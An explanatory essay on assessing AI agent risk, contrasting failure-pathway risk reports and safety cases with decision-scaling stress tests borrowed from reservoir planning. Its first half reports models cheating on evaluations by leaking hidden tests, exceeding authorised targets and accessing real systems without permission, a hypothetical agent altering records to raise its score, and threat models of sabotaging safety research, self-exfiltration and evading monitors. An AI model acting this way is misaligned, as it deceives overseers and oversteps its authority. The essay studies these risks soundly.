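# Assessing how vulnerable an AI deployment is without first predicting its failures

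## How risk assessments of AI agents depend on forecasts

A risk assessment of an AI system is a structured attempt to find out how the system could cause harm and whether the people responsible can accept that harm. Assessors usually list the ways the system might fail, then gather evidence on each. Some engineers who face a similar task in planning reservoirs for a changing climate work in the opposite order. They measure how a reservoir system responds to stress, find the conditions under which its performance becomes unacceptable, and only then ask how likely those conditions are. Whether this order also works for AI depends on what an assessor has to forecast, and "forecast" can mean more than one thing.

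### An agent that handles refunds

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as software, databases or email. For example, an online shop might put an agent in charge of refunds. When a customer writes that a coat arrived torn, the agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy, asks for a photograph if required, refunds the customer and emails them. Even a chatbot that only answers questions can do damage. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The refund agent can make the same sort of mistake and then act on it by moving money.

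The agent's deployment is the whole arrangement in which the model works: the shop's instructions, the database and payment system, the largest sum the agent may pay without asking, the staff who review its decisions, and the customers. Two shops can run the same model in quite different deployments, such as one with a $50 limit and one with no limit. Pan and colleagues therefore want evidence about the exact configuration in use, and want the operator to retest whatever a new prompt, tool or model affects.

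*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 percent of survey respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The tasks have also grown longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a new and harder task set, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

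Those hours measure difficulty. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, the evaluation group behind both figures, explains, a 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much sooner. A refund takes a person a few minutes, so it counts as easy on this scale, but a shop needs an agent that gets far more than half its refunds right. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure accurately. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and agents have done worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long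 as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even a high capability score therefore doesn't establish how a particular deployment will behave when something goes wrong.

Task failure is when an agent does its job badly. The refund agent might refund the wrong order, or pay twice because the payment system timed out and it tried again. Misaligned conduct is when an agent pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Suppose the shop scores the agent on how many complaints it closes. With no fault in the software, the agent might raise its score by closing complaints without answering them, or by changing a delivery date in the order record so that a late claim falls inside the policy.

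Testers have seen this kind of conduct in real models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It counts a model as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. It adds that the prompts in that software can influence the rate, so the rate is specific to the set-up rather than a fixed trait of the model.

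Pan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They separate failures of an agent's operating loop, such as skipping a check or retrying without limit, from failures of conduct, in which its actions violate authorisation, honesty, privacy or oversight. They classify failures by what an observer can see. This helps an assessor who cannot tell what the agent is aiming for, since the altered delivery date will appear in a log whatever the reason for it. However, an agent that breaks a rule by mistake is then classed with one that breaks it to raise its score.

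A stressor is a condition that makes acceptable performance harder. For the refund agent, it could be an order database that lags behind events, a message that fits either of two orders, or a conflict between closing complaints quickly and following the policy. An impossible task is also a stressor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI designed the test with an earlier incident in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the later model, never did. That is a large change between two models from one company. The test covers only one kind of stressor, so a shop would learn little from it about how an agent handles a lagging database.

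The shop also has to set a threshold, the level of performance or conduct below which the agent is unacceptable. It might require 999 correct payments in every 1,000 and no altered records. Suppose testers vary the database lag from zero to 48 hours and include some ambiguous messages. Payments stay above the threshold unless the lag exceeds six hours and the message is also ambiguous, in which case only 970 in 1,000 are correct. That combination is a vulnerability, meaning a region of stressor conditions in which the system falls below its threshold. The definition doesn't depend on how probable those conditions are, so the combination would be a vulnerability even if the shop's database had never lagged by more than a minute.

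### Where the forecasts enter

An assessor of the refund agent may have to forecast which failures will occur, which conditions the agent will meet, and how likely those conditions are.

The familiar kind of forecast is a list of possible failures. The assessor writes down "the agent pays the same refund twice" or "a fraudster talks the agent into paying for a parcel that did arrive", traces the path from cause to loss, and looks for evidence on each path. The list is a forecast even if it contains no numbers, because the assessor uses it to decide what to test, and a failure that nobody thought of gets no test of its own.

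Forecasting conditions means predicting what the agent will encounter. Customers may write in a language the shop did not plan for, the payment provider may change its interface, and someone may paste hidden instructions into a complaint. Pan and colleagues group such conditions into an operational envelope, which covers the intended users, the inputs, the assumptions about tools, the expected drift in context and the adversarial conditions. To specify the expected drift, someone has to judge how much conditions will change while the agent is in service.

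Likelihood is the hardest of the three to get from records. The shop may have logs that show how many days a year its database lags by more than six hours. For rarer problems it must rely on other people's experience, and the published material is mostly accounts of incidents. Pan and colleagues point out that such records rarely include exposure, the amount of use during which the incidents occurred, so a count of incidents does not give a rate. Forty double refunds, for example, could be 1% of 4,000 refunds or 0.001% of four million.

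An assessor can give up one of these forecasts and keep the others. The testers who varied the database lag did not have to guess beforehand how the agent would go wrong, which could have been through double payments, unjustified refusals or altered records. But they chose to vary the lag rather than some other condition because they judged it worth worrying about. Before the shop pays for a faster database, it will also want to estimate how often the lag occurs. An assessment that doesn't predict failures can therefore still depend on other forecasts. An assessor can also list possible failures in detail without estimating the probability of any of them.

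Defining failure is different from predicting it. In the scheme of Pan and colleagues, a claim that a system is reliable needs a failure definition, an operational envelope and documented evidence. Assessors need the definition because they can't measure performance without a threshold. But a shop that requires 999 correct payments in 1,000 has defined failure without predicting whether or how it will happen. The distinction is less clear for misaligned conduct, because testers may need to anticipate a failure to detect it. For example, they will catch an altered delivery date only if they thought to compare the records before and after.

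### Deep uncertainty and predict-then-act

The choice of method would matter less if forecasts were good, but assessors of AI agents often work under deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of the system or the value of outcomes. All three problems can arise with the refund agent. The shop's finance manager and its security engineer may differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of how often people will attempt fraud. Neither has a reliable model of how the agent will respond to a message unlike any in its tests. The shop and its customers may also disagree about which error is worse, with the shop most concerned about refunds wrongly paid and customers about refunds wrongly refused.

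A risk assessment that depends on what next year's models can do is subject to all the uncertainty of capability forecasts, and forecasters can lose confidence in their estimates within weeks. In mid-January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Seven weeks later, a newer model had measured about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts "much too conservative". In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to the original estimate of 24, but they used a harder set of tasks, so their result does not show that the January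 forecast was right.

Predict-then-act is the conventional way to turn forecasts into decisions. The analyst first estimates how likely each future is, then ranks the options. The best option is the one with the largest expected value, Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of future j and uᵢⱼ is the value of option i in that future. Suppose the shop is choosing between an agent that pays every refund without approval and one that needs staff approval for refunds above $50, and that the daily gain or loss is as follows (the figures are invented).

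| Option | Database up to date | Database lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays alone | +$400 | −$3,800 |
| Staff approve refunds above $50 | +$200 | $0 |

If the database lags on 1 percent of days, the agent that pays alone gains an average of $358 a day and the supervised agent gains $198. If it lags on 10 percent of days, the agent that pays alone loses an average of $20 a day and the supervised agent gains $180. The better choice therefore depends on how often the database will lag. If the finance manager estimates 1 percent and the engineer estimates 10, the analysis cannot settle which agent to use until they agree on an estimate.

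An analysis can instead start with the options and work out when one is better than the other. If p is the share of days on which the database lags, the two options are worth 400 − 4,200p and 200 − 200p, which are equal when p is 0.05. The manager and the engineer still disagree about p, but they now only need to find out whether the database lags on more or less than one day in twenty. If their estimates had been 1 and 3 percent, both would have favored the first option, and they would not have needed to resolve the difference. The table may also help them think of an option it doesn't include, such as a rule that the agent makes no payments while the records are more than six hours old.

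This version still needs a probability, but only at a later step, and a rough estimate is enough if it falls on the correct side of 5 percent. Both calculations treat the dollar figures as given, though for a new kind of agent they may be as uncertain as the probabilities.

### Three places to start

The question is how far an assessor can establish the vulnerabilities of an AI deployment without first predicting its failures, and how much of the method developed for reservoirs still works when the system under stress is an agent. Companies already use test results to decide what agents may do. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56 percent said they allow some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, with no human review, or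 are building towards this within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect who answered, but even at the lower figure, a great deal depends on what the evaluations measure.

There are three views on where an assessment should start. AI developers generally start their risk reports from named failures and collect evidence on each path from cause to harm. Water planners who use decision scaling start from the system's sensitivity. They put the system under a range of stresses to find where it falls below its threshold, and only then use forecasts to weigh what they found. Robust decision making (RDM) starts from a proposed plan, such as letting the refund agent pay up to $50 on its own, and runs it through many simulated futures to find those in which it fails.

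## The case for starting from named failures

Assessors who start from named failures list the paths from cause to harm. For each path, they ask whether the model could follow it, whether it would, and what would stop it. They think the list is worth making, even though it is a forecast, because the worst failures may be so rare that testers would never find one by chance.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

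A long example is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

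Anthropic names eight pathways to that harm. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage that research. It could plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without authorisation. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

Sabotage of safety research is one example of a named failure. Staff might ask a model to test its successor for dangerous behaviour, and the model might delete the worst results. The successor would then go into use with a flaw that nobody knows about. For this to happen, the model must be able to alter the results without leaving a trace, be inclined to do so, and get past the company's monitoring.

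Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because a long record without detected sabotage is good evidence that there was none only if the model cannot hide its misconduct.

On inclination, Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from kinds it may have missed. Known misalignment played a part when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents published with earlier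 models. In the risk report, it judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low.

Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment affecting most of their behaviour. It gives four grounds. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no such misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot. The current models' training probably did not create such a problem, and the company's alignment assessment did not find one. Anthropic rates each ground alone as making the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion comes from combining them. Combining them is reasonable when they could fail separately, but at least two depend on the claim about covert capabilities, because a model that could conceal its conduct would pass the alignment assessment, and its predecessors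 might have appeared aligned for the same reason.

The ratings combine as follows. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in particular situations.

| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
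| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low | Likely |

The safeguards include automated monitors that review records of the models' work afterwards, and controls that can block an action, such as code review and sandboxes that cut a model off from real systems. For harms it could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of those would be monitored, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then act in time. As an invented example, suppose monitors catch one attempt in five. A model that needs only one attempt would escape notice 80 percent of the time, but a model that needs ten would do so only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), if each attempt is caught or missed independently.

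The calculation is less comforting if the model has found a blind spot, because it can then use the same one ten times. Monitoring has also had gaps, including an instance Zvi Mowshowitz picks out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. A model that needs only one attempt is a problem even if monitoring covers everything. In a pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable execution while avoiding detection, but less about harms that could come from one-off actions.

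Anthropic calls the risk that remains after all this "low". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for previous models. The August report lists four ways the new rating could still be too favourable. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, or their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. They might recognise tests more often than the company thinks, which could make their good behaviour in tests misleading. Some context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

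### Other methods that begin with a list

Engineers have long used similar reasoning for machines. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team records how each part of a system can fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice, and which control would prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues adapt this to AI with four levels of failure: failures of technical components, such as a wrong prediction or a broken database connection; failures in an agent's operating loop; failures in its conduct; and failures in networks of agents or in the way people govern them.

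A single incident can involve all four levels. In Pan and colleagues' example, an agent in a cybersecurity test finds a route to the outside, which is a component failure. It continues beyond its sandbox, which is a loop failure, and affects real systems without authorisation, which is a conduct failure. The incident also reveals weak oversight of the test, which is a governance failure.

Their table of failures is practical. For unsafe actions, it lists causes such as ambiguous procedures, excess permissions and a mistaken target. The warning signs include attempts to reach credentials or make destructive calls, and the controls include human confirmation and an independent gate that checks each action. The online shop with the refund agent could apply that entry by adding a payment gate that refuses any refund larger than the price of the order.

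Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for industries such as nuclear power, where they break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and place that harm in bands of likelihood and severity. Assessors are also asked to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

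For example, suppose a shop's payment system times out on one refund in 1,000, the agent then pays again without checking one time in ten, and the bank's duplicate filter misses the second payment one time in 20. If each probability accounts for the steps before it, the shop will pay twice on one refund in 200,000. But the outage that caused the timeout might also disable the filter, which would then miss nearly every second payment and raise the rate to about one in 10,000. Pan and colleagues warn of this problem with teams of agents. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so an assessor who adds a second agent as a checker cannot simply multiply the two error rates.

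Safety cases put more weight on the argument as a whole. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind outlined a safety case covering scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim its developer did not intend, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They reasoned that a scheming model would need to get around oversight and understand its own situation. They built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level. The argument resembles Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, and it too will no longer hold once models pass the tests.

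Stephen Barrett led a review of that case in 2026. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) then used both the case and the review to study a fictional company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. A case about the model alone did not settle the company's decision, so the team also had to ask how quickly the company would respond after detecting a problem, whether the model's capabilities might grow while the argument was still in force, and what would happen to code already inside robots it had sold. They add that AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases to build on.

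Barrett and colleagues worry more broadly that a finished safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Writing a good one used to be evidence that its writers did, but developers now work under time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent. This matters more as companies build safety cases into their procedures. OpenAI introduced them in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

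European regulators also ask for named failures. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), developers of the most capable models identify systemic risks, write scenarios for how each could come about, and gather evidence on them. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's binding AI Act has required these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks since August 2025. A company can show that it complies by following the Code or by other means. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

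### Why name the failure first

The case for these methods is strongest for failures that are both rare and severe. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. An average over ordinary tasks can therefore leave out most of the risk. The shop's double refunds occur once in 200,000 refunds, so testers would need about 600,000 randomly chosen refunds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. If they know the steps that lead to a double refund, they can test each one separately. They can force a timeout and see how often the agent pays again, and they can send duplicate payments to the filter. A few hundred trials of each would give a usable estimate.

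Random testing would miss some harms no matter how many tests were run. For example, a model cannot sabotage safety research in a test that doesn't include any. An assessor who suspects sabotage has to build a setting in which the model could carry it out, with results worth altering and some apparent chance of altering them undetected.

Testers also know from the name what to record, such as the original delivery dates in the shop's order records. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests where failures are more likely or more severe, with corrupted memory, injected faults and tools that the agent has no authority to use. Testers could vary these stressors without a list of failures, but somebody had to think of memory poisoning before anyone would corrupt an agent's memory on purpose.

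Defenders of the approach also value that outsiders can check a written claim. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect misalignment if it existed. In May, in a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text of both reports. Three days after publishing its April update, Anthropic itself clarified that its red-teamers, who deliberately try to defeat safeguards, had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than all of it. The original wording could have led readers to think the safeguard was better tested than it was.

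However, an auditor can only check a claim that is definite enough. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies generally do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. A claim that a risk is "somewhat unlikely" is easier to examine than no claim at all, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the evidence supports it.

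### Failures missing from the list

The main objection is that the list may be incomplete. Anthropic treats total risk as the sum of the risks from the eight pathways, from pathways it has not named, and from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers. Strong evidence on the eight pathways lowers only the first. For unnamed pathways, Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that it thought carefully and these are the possibilities it found. No test result supports that claim the way a monitoring record supports a claim about detection.

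Assessors can also miss failures in their own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and its disclosure led the company to raise its rating of that risk for the past period. The list had always included the harm but not the lapse in the safeguard. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that an attack on the systems used for assurance can itself lead to harm.

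Defenders reply that lists improve with experience. Pan and colleagues' table includes containment failures during evaluations, with causes such as reduced safeguards and overlap with real targets, and they cite several such incidents from 2026. Anthropic's own list has changed less. The eight pathways that METR (2026) listed from the February sabotage report were the same as those in August, apart from the wording. Anthropic did rework the argument around them, replacing four general claims with eight and broadening what its February *Risk Report* (2026) had called "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

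Defenders also back up their lists with open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model's behaviour without a particular failure in mind. The EU Code requires some of it. Large searches of past behaviour can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which models had reached real systems belonging to others. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

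The search was very wide and corrected a real omission. But it looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it could find more cases of a failure Anthropic already knew about, in places nobody had thought to look. A model that quietly withheld effort on safety research would have left no such sign.

### METR's verdict on the misalignment section

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

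Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

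The review is good evidence that outsiders can audit a case built on named failures, since the reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of its support. It is much weaker evidence that the method will keep working, because the argument from limited capability is the one most likely to fail as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

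## The case for starting from a system's sensitivity

Water planners began stress-testing their systems first and leaving forecasts until last because studies that started with forecasts often gave them little they could act on.

### Why water planners reversed the order

A conventional climate study follows the predict-then-act approach. Its prediction comes from a general circulation model, which simulates the planet's atmosphere and oceans. Analysts adjust the model's projection of temperature and rainfall to the scale of one river basin, then feed it into a model of how rain becomes streamflow. They feed the streamflow into a model of the reservoirs to learn how the reservoirs would perform if the projection came true.

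Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012), in *Decision scaling*, argue that climate projections are a poor tool for finding risks. Even a large set of them contains few futures compared with the tens of thousands of years of weather that a statistical model can generate. Projections also have biases that may keep analysts from finding plausible dangers. The spread among them is only a lower bound on the range of uncertainty, because the climate could change in ways that none of the models reproduces.

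Ray and Brown (2015) support the last point in *Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design*, a guide written for the World Bank. They note that the range of projections widened from one generation of models to the next, so the earlier range had been too narrow. They add that the models are least accurate for local floods and droughts, which matter most to a water project.

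Planners also struggle when projections vary widely. If no action is needed under one projection and a very expensive dam is needed under another, planners have no basis for choosing between them. In *Climate Change Risk Faced by the California Central Valley Water Resource System*, Schwarz, Ray and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier studies of that system, all of which had started from climate projections. The results had often caused concern but had not led to significant investment or action.

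Brown and colleagues therefore ask only whether the climate that favours one action is more or less likely than the climate that favours another, which is a narrower question than what the future climate will be. The shop with the refund agent could likewise ask only whether its database would lag on more than one day in twenty.

Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues had taken a similar approach to flood risk in 2010, in *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies*. As Brown and colleagues describe it, they first built a function that gave future flood risk for any change in climate, then used it to show what a set of projections would mean. The function doesn't depend on which projections an analyst believes, so the analyst can place new ones on it without running the flood models again. Critics dispute whether the choice of which changes to test can be neutral, but keeping the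 function separate from the projections is useful even if that choice can't be neutral.

### How decision scaling works

Decision scaling adds a decision to this kind of analysis. Planners first agree on a threshold with the people who depend on the system, asking them which conditions have caused trouble before and how bad performance would have to get before something had to change. For a proposed dam, the threshold might be the point at which costs exceed benefits. In a study of the Great Lakes, it was a set of lake levels that different groups of users could accept. This step brings some specific failures into the analysis, since people will mention the droughts they have lived through.

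The next step is the climate stress test, in which the planners run a model of the system under every climate that is even remotely plausible, without yet considering how probable each one is. They can generate a very long series of random weather or work through a grid, for example by combining each half-degree of warming with each 10 percent change in rainfall. They vary the conditions together because some failures need two changes at once. Where physics links two variables, such as the weather in neighbouring valleys, the test has to preserve the link, or it will include weather that could never happen.

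The planners then look for a simple relationship between climate and performance:

Y = g(v)

v is a short list of climate statistics, such as average temperature and rainfall over 30 years or more, and Y is the system's performance over the same period. The function g, the response surface, replaces the whole chain of models, so once the planners have fitted it, they can calculate performance under a new projection almost instantly. For the refund agent, v could be the database lag and the share of ambiguous messages, and Y the number of correct payments in 1,000.

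With the response surface in hand, the planners find the best decision at each point and group the points that share one. If the only options are to upgrade the reservoir or leave it alone, they get two regions, with the threshold as the boundary. The expected loss from a decision d is

r(d) = Σᵢ L(d, θᵢ) Pr(θᵢ)

where θᵢ is region i, L(d, θᵢ) is the loss from decision d if the climate ends up in that region, and Pr(θᵢ) is the probability that it does. The best decision has the smallest r. This is the expected-value calculation from the refund example with losses in place of gains. The difference is that the analyst didn't choose the possible futures in advance, because the regions came out of the stress test.

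The formula becomes much simpler if performance can only pass or fail. Let the loss be 1 when Y is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected loss from leaving the reservoir alone is then

r = 1 × Pr(failing region) + 0 × Pr(passing region) = Pr(failing region)

The planners now have only one probability to estimate. However, a pass/fail loss counts a reservoir that narrowly misses its target the same as one that runs dry. Brown and colleagues also allow for a continuous loss function, which depends on the size of the failure. They use the pass/fail version partly because it shows the probability directly, whereas an average loss would combine it with other numbers.

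Climate projections come in at the last step, to weigh the regions. Ideally, the planners would use Bayes' theorem:

Pr(θᵢ | projection) ∝ Pr(projection | θᵢ) × Pr(θᵢ)

The first term on the right measures skill, meaning how likely the models are to give this projection if the climate ends up in region i. A weather forecaster can estimate skill from thousands of past forecasts, but no such record exists for projections of the 2070s. Brown and colleagues instead weight each projection equally, so a region's probability is the share of projections that fall inside it. They describe the result as a subjective probability that is useful for setting priorities, not as the true chance of failure.

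The climate models still have faults, but those faults matter less at this stage. Biased projections can lead planners to give a weakness too little weight, but they can't prevent planners from finding it if the tests covered a wide enough range.

### A reservoir system near Boston

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of the Quabbin and Wachusett reservoirs, which supply metropolitan Boston. The two reservoirs have 255 billion gallons of usable storage. They assume that customers need 300 million gallons a day, the most the system can safely yield. Actual demand is well below that, so the results do not describe Boston's real risk.

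The researchers generated 50,000 years of monthly inflows, net of evaporation, and cut them into 1,000 segments of 50 years. For each segment they calculated reliability, meaning how often the reservoirs delivered all the water customers wanted. Of the various inflow statistics they compared with reliability, the annual average alone explained 98 percent of the variance in reliability. The timing of the inflow within the year made no difference, because the reservoirs are large enough to store water from one year to the next.

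The researchers used existing regression equations for streamflow in the northeastern United States to link inflow to climate. This gave them reliability as a function of average temperature and rainfall. For illustration, they set the threshold at 95 percent, a typical planning target. Reliability hardly changed across most combinations of temperature and rainfall. It fell steeply where temperatures rose a lot and rainfall rose only a little, because the extra rain did not make up for the extra evaporation.

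Finally, they placed 39 climate projections on the surface, averaged over four periods between 2000 and 2100. In every period the median reliability was well above 95 percent. A few projections fell below the threshold, and one fell far below it. The estimated probability of failure was less than 15 percent in each period, or at most five of the 39 projections.

Brown and colleagues conclude from the projections that immediate action is not needed. They also advise planners to keep watching the climate, to consider how they would handle a drought lasting several years, and not to treat the one very bad projection as impossible.

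That conclusion depends on how bad each mistake would be. Choosing the action that suits the more probable region treats a water shortage and an unnecessary upgrade as equally bad. If a shortage were ten times as bad, planners should act whenever the probability of failure was above about 9 percent (1/11), so they could not decide from an estimate of "less than 15 percent" alone. The stress test showed where the reservoirs fail, but planners would still need to compare the harm from each mistake.

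### Lessons for other systems

In the Boston example, the reservoirs failed under projections with fairly high warming and little extra rain. The projections with the greatest warming stayed above the threshold, so they must also have brought more rain. Analysts often save time by testing only the projections at the edges of the range, assuming that these cover everything in between. Here they could have tested the hottest projection, found that the reservoirs passed, and missed the failures.

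The refund agent has the same kind of weakness, since it falls short only when a long lag coincides with an ambiguous message. A tester who tried the longest lag only with clear messages would approve it. This is one of the better arguments for varying several stressors together, and it isn't specific to water.

If the response function fits poorly, the climate may have little influence on performance, or its influence may be too complicated to express in a few statistics. Brown and colleagues give the example of brief floods in small basins, which depend mostly on local weather. They think no method of climate analysis is likely to help much when the relationship is weak, and they see it as an advantage that planners learn this before paying for detailed projections.

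For an AI agent, a poor fit would be harder to interpret. The agent's mistakes might depend on the exact wording of a message, which a general scale of ambiguity would not capture. The tester would then see a weak relationship between ambiguity and errors even though the agent was very sensitive to what customers wrote. A poor fit is a good reason to distrust the response surface, but not evidence that the agent is safe.

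The example also had a limitation that a good fit could not reveal. The researchers varied average temperature and rainfall but kept the climate's year-to-year variability, and the tendency of dry years to follow one another, at their historical values. If dry years clustered more than in the past, the reservoirs could run short even with the same average rainfall. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. The 98 percent figure is little reassurance, because all 50,000 years came from one statistical model with the same underlying variability. The average was bound to look important when the other main influences could differ only by chance.

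A tester could make the same mistake with the refund agent by varying the lag while sending every message separately. If outages cause many customers to complain at once, the agent might face long lag and many messages at the same time, a combination the test never included. An assessor should therefore report what the test held fixed as well as what it varied.

### Stress tests in Colorado and California

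The Colorado Springs water utility used decision scaling for its long-term water plan, working with the University of Massachusetts and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The utility supplies about 458,000 people and gets about 70 percent of its water from the other side of the continental divide, through four diversions from the Upper Colorado River basin. A study of its reliability therefore had to model two river basins and the rules for sharing their water.

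The team started with 10,000 simulated weather histories and narrowed them to seven that covered the range of natural variation, from mild to severe droughts. They combined each of the seven with five levels of rainfall and ten levels of temperature, giving 350 cases of 59 years each. One run of the Upper Colorado model took nearly 40 minutes on a desktop computer, so the whole set would have taken almost ten days on a single machine. Run times this long limit how many conditions planners can test, even with a good model.

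The threshold was strict, in that the system failed unless it met indoor demand for the whole 59 years. At current demand, it coped with moderate warming and drying but failed when warming exceeded about 2.2°C and rainfall also declined. At the demand the utility expected around 2050, it failed even if the climate did not change. The team had designed the stress test around climate, but the city's growth turned out to be the more urgent problem. They found this only because they had included demand as one of the conditions.

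They then estimated the probability of failure at current demand in two ways. When they treated every climate model as independent, the probability was essentially zero. But many of the models share code, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. When the team allowed for this, the probability rose to 0.7 percent, which they considered too high to ignore for an event that would leave homes without water. They didn't have to repeat the stress test for either calculation.

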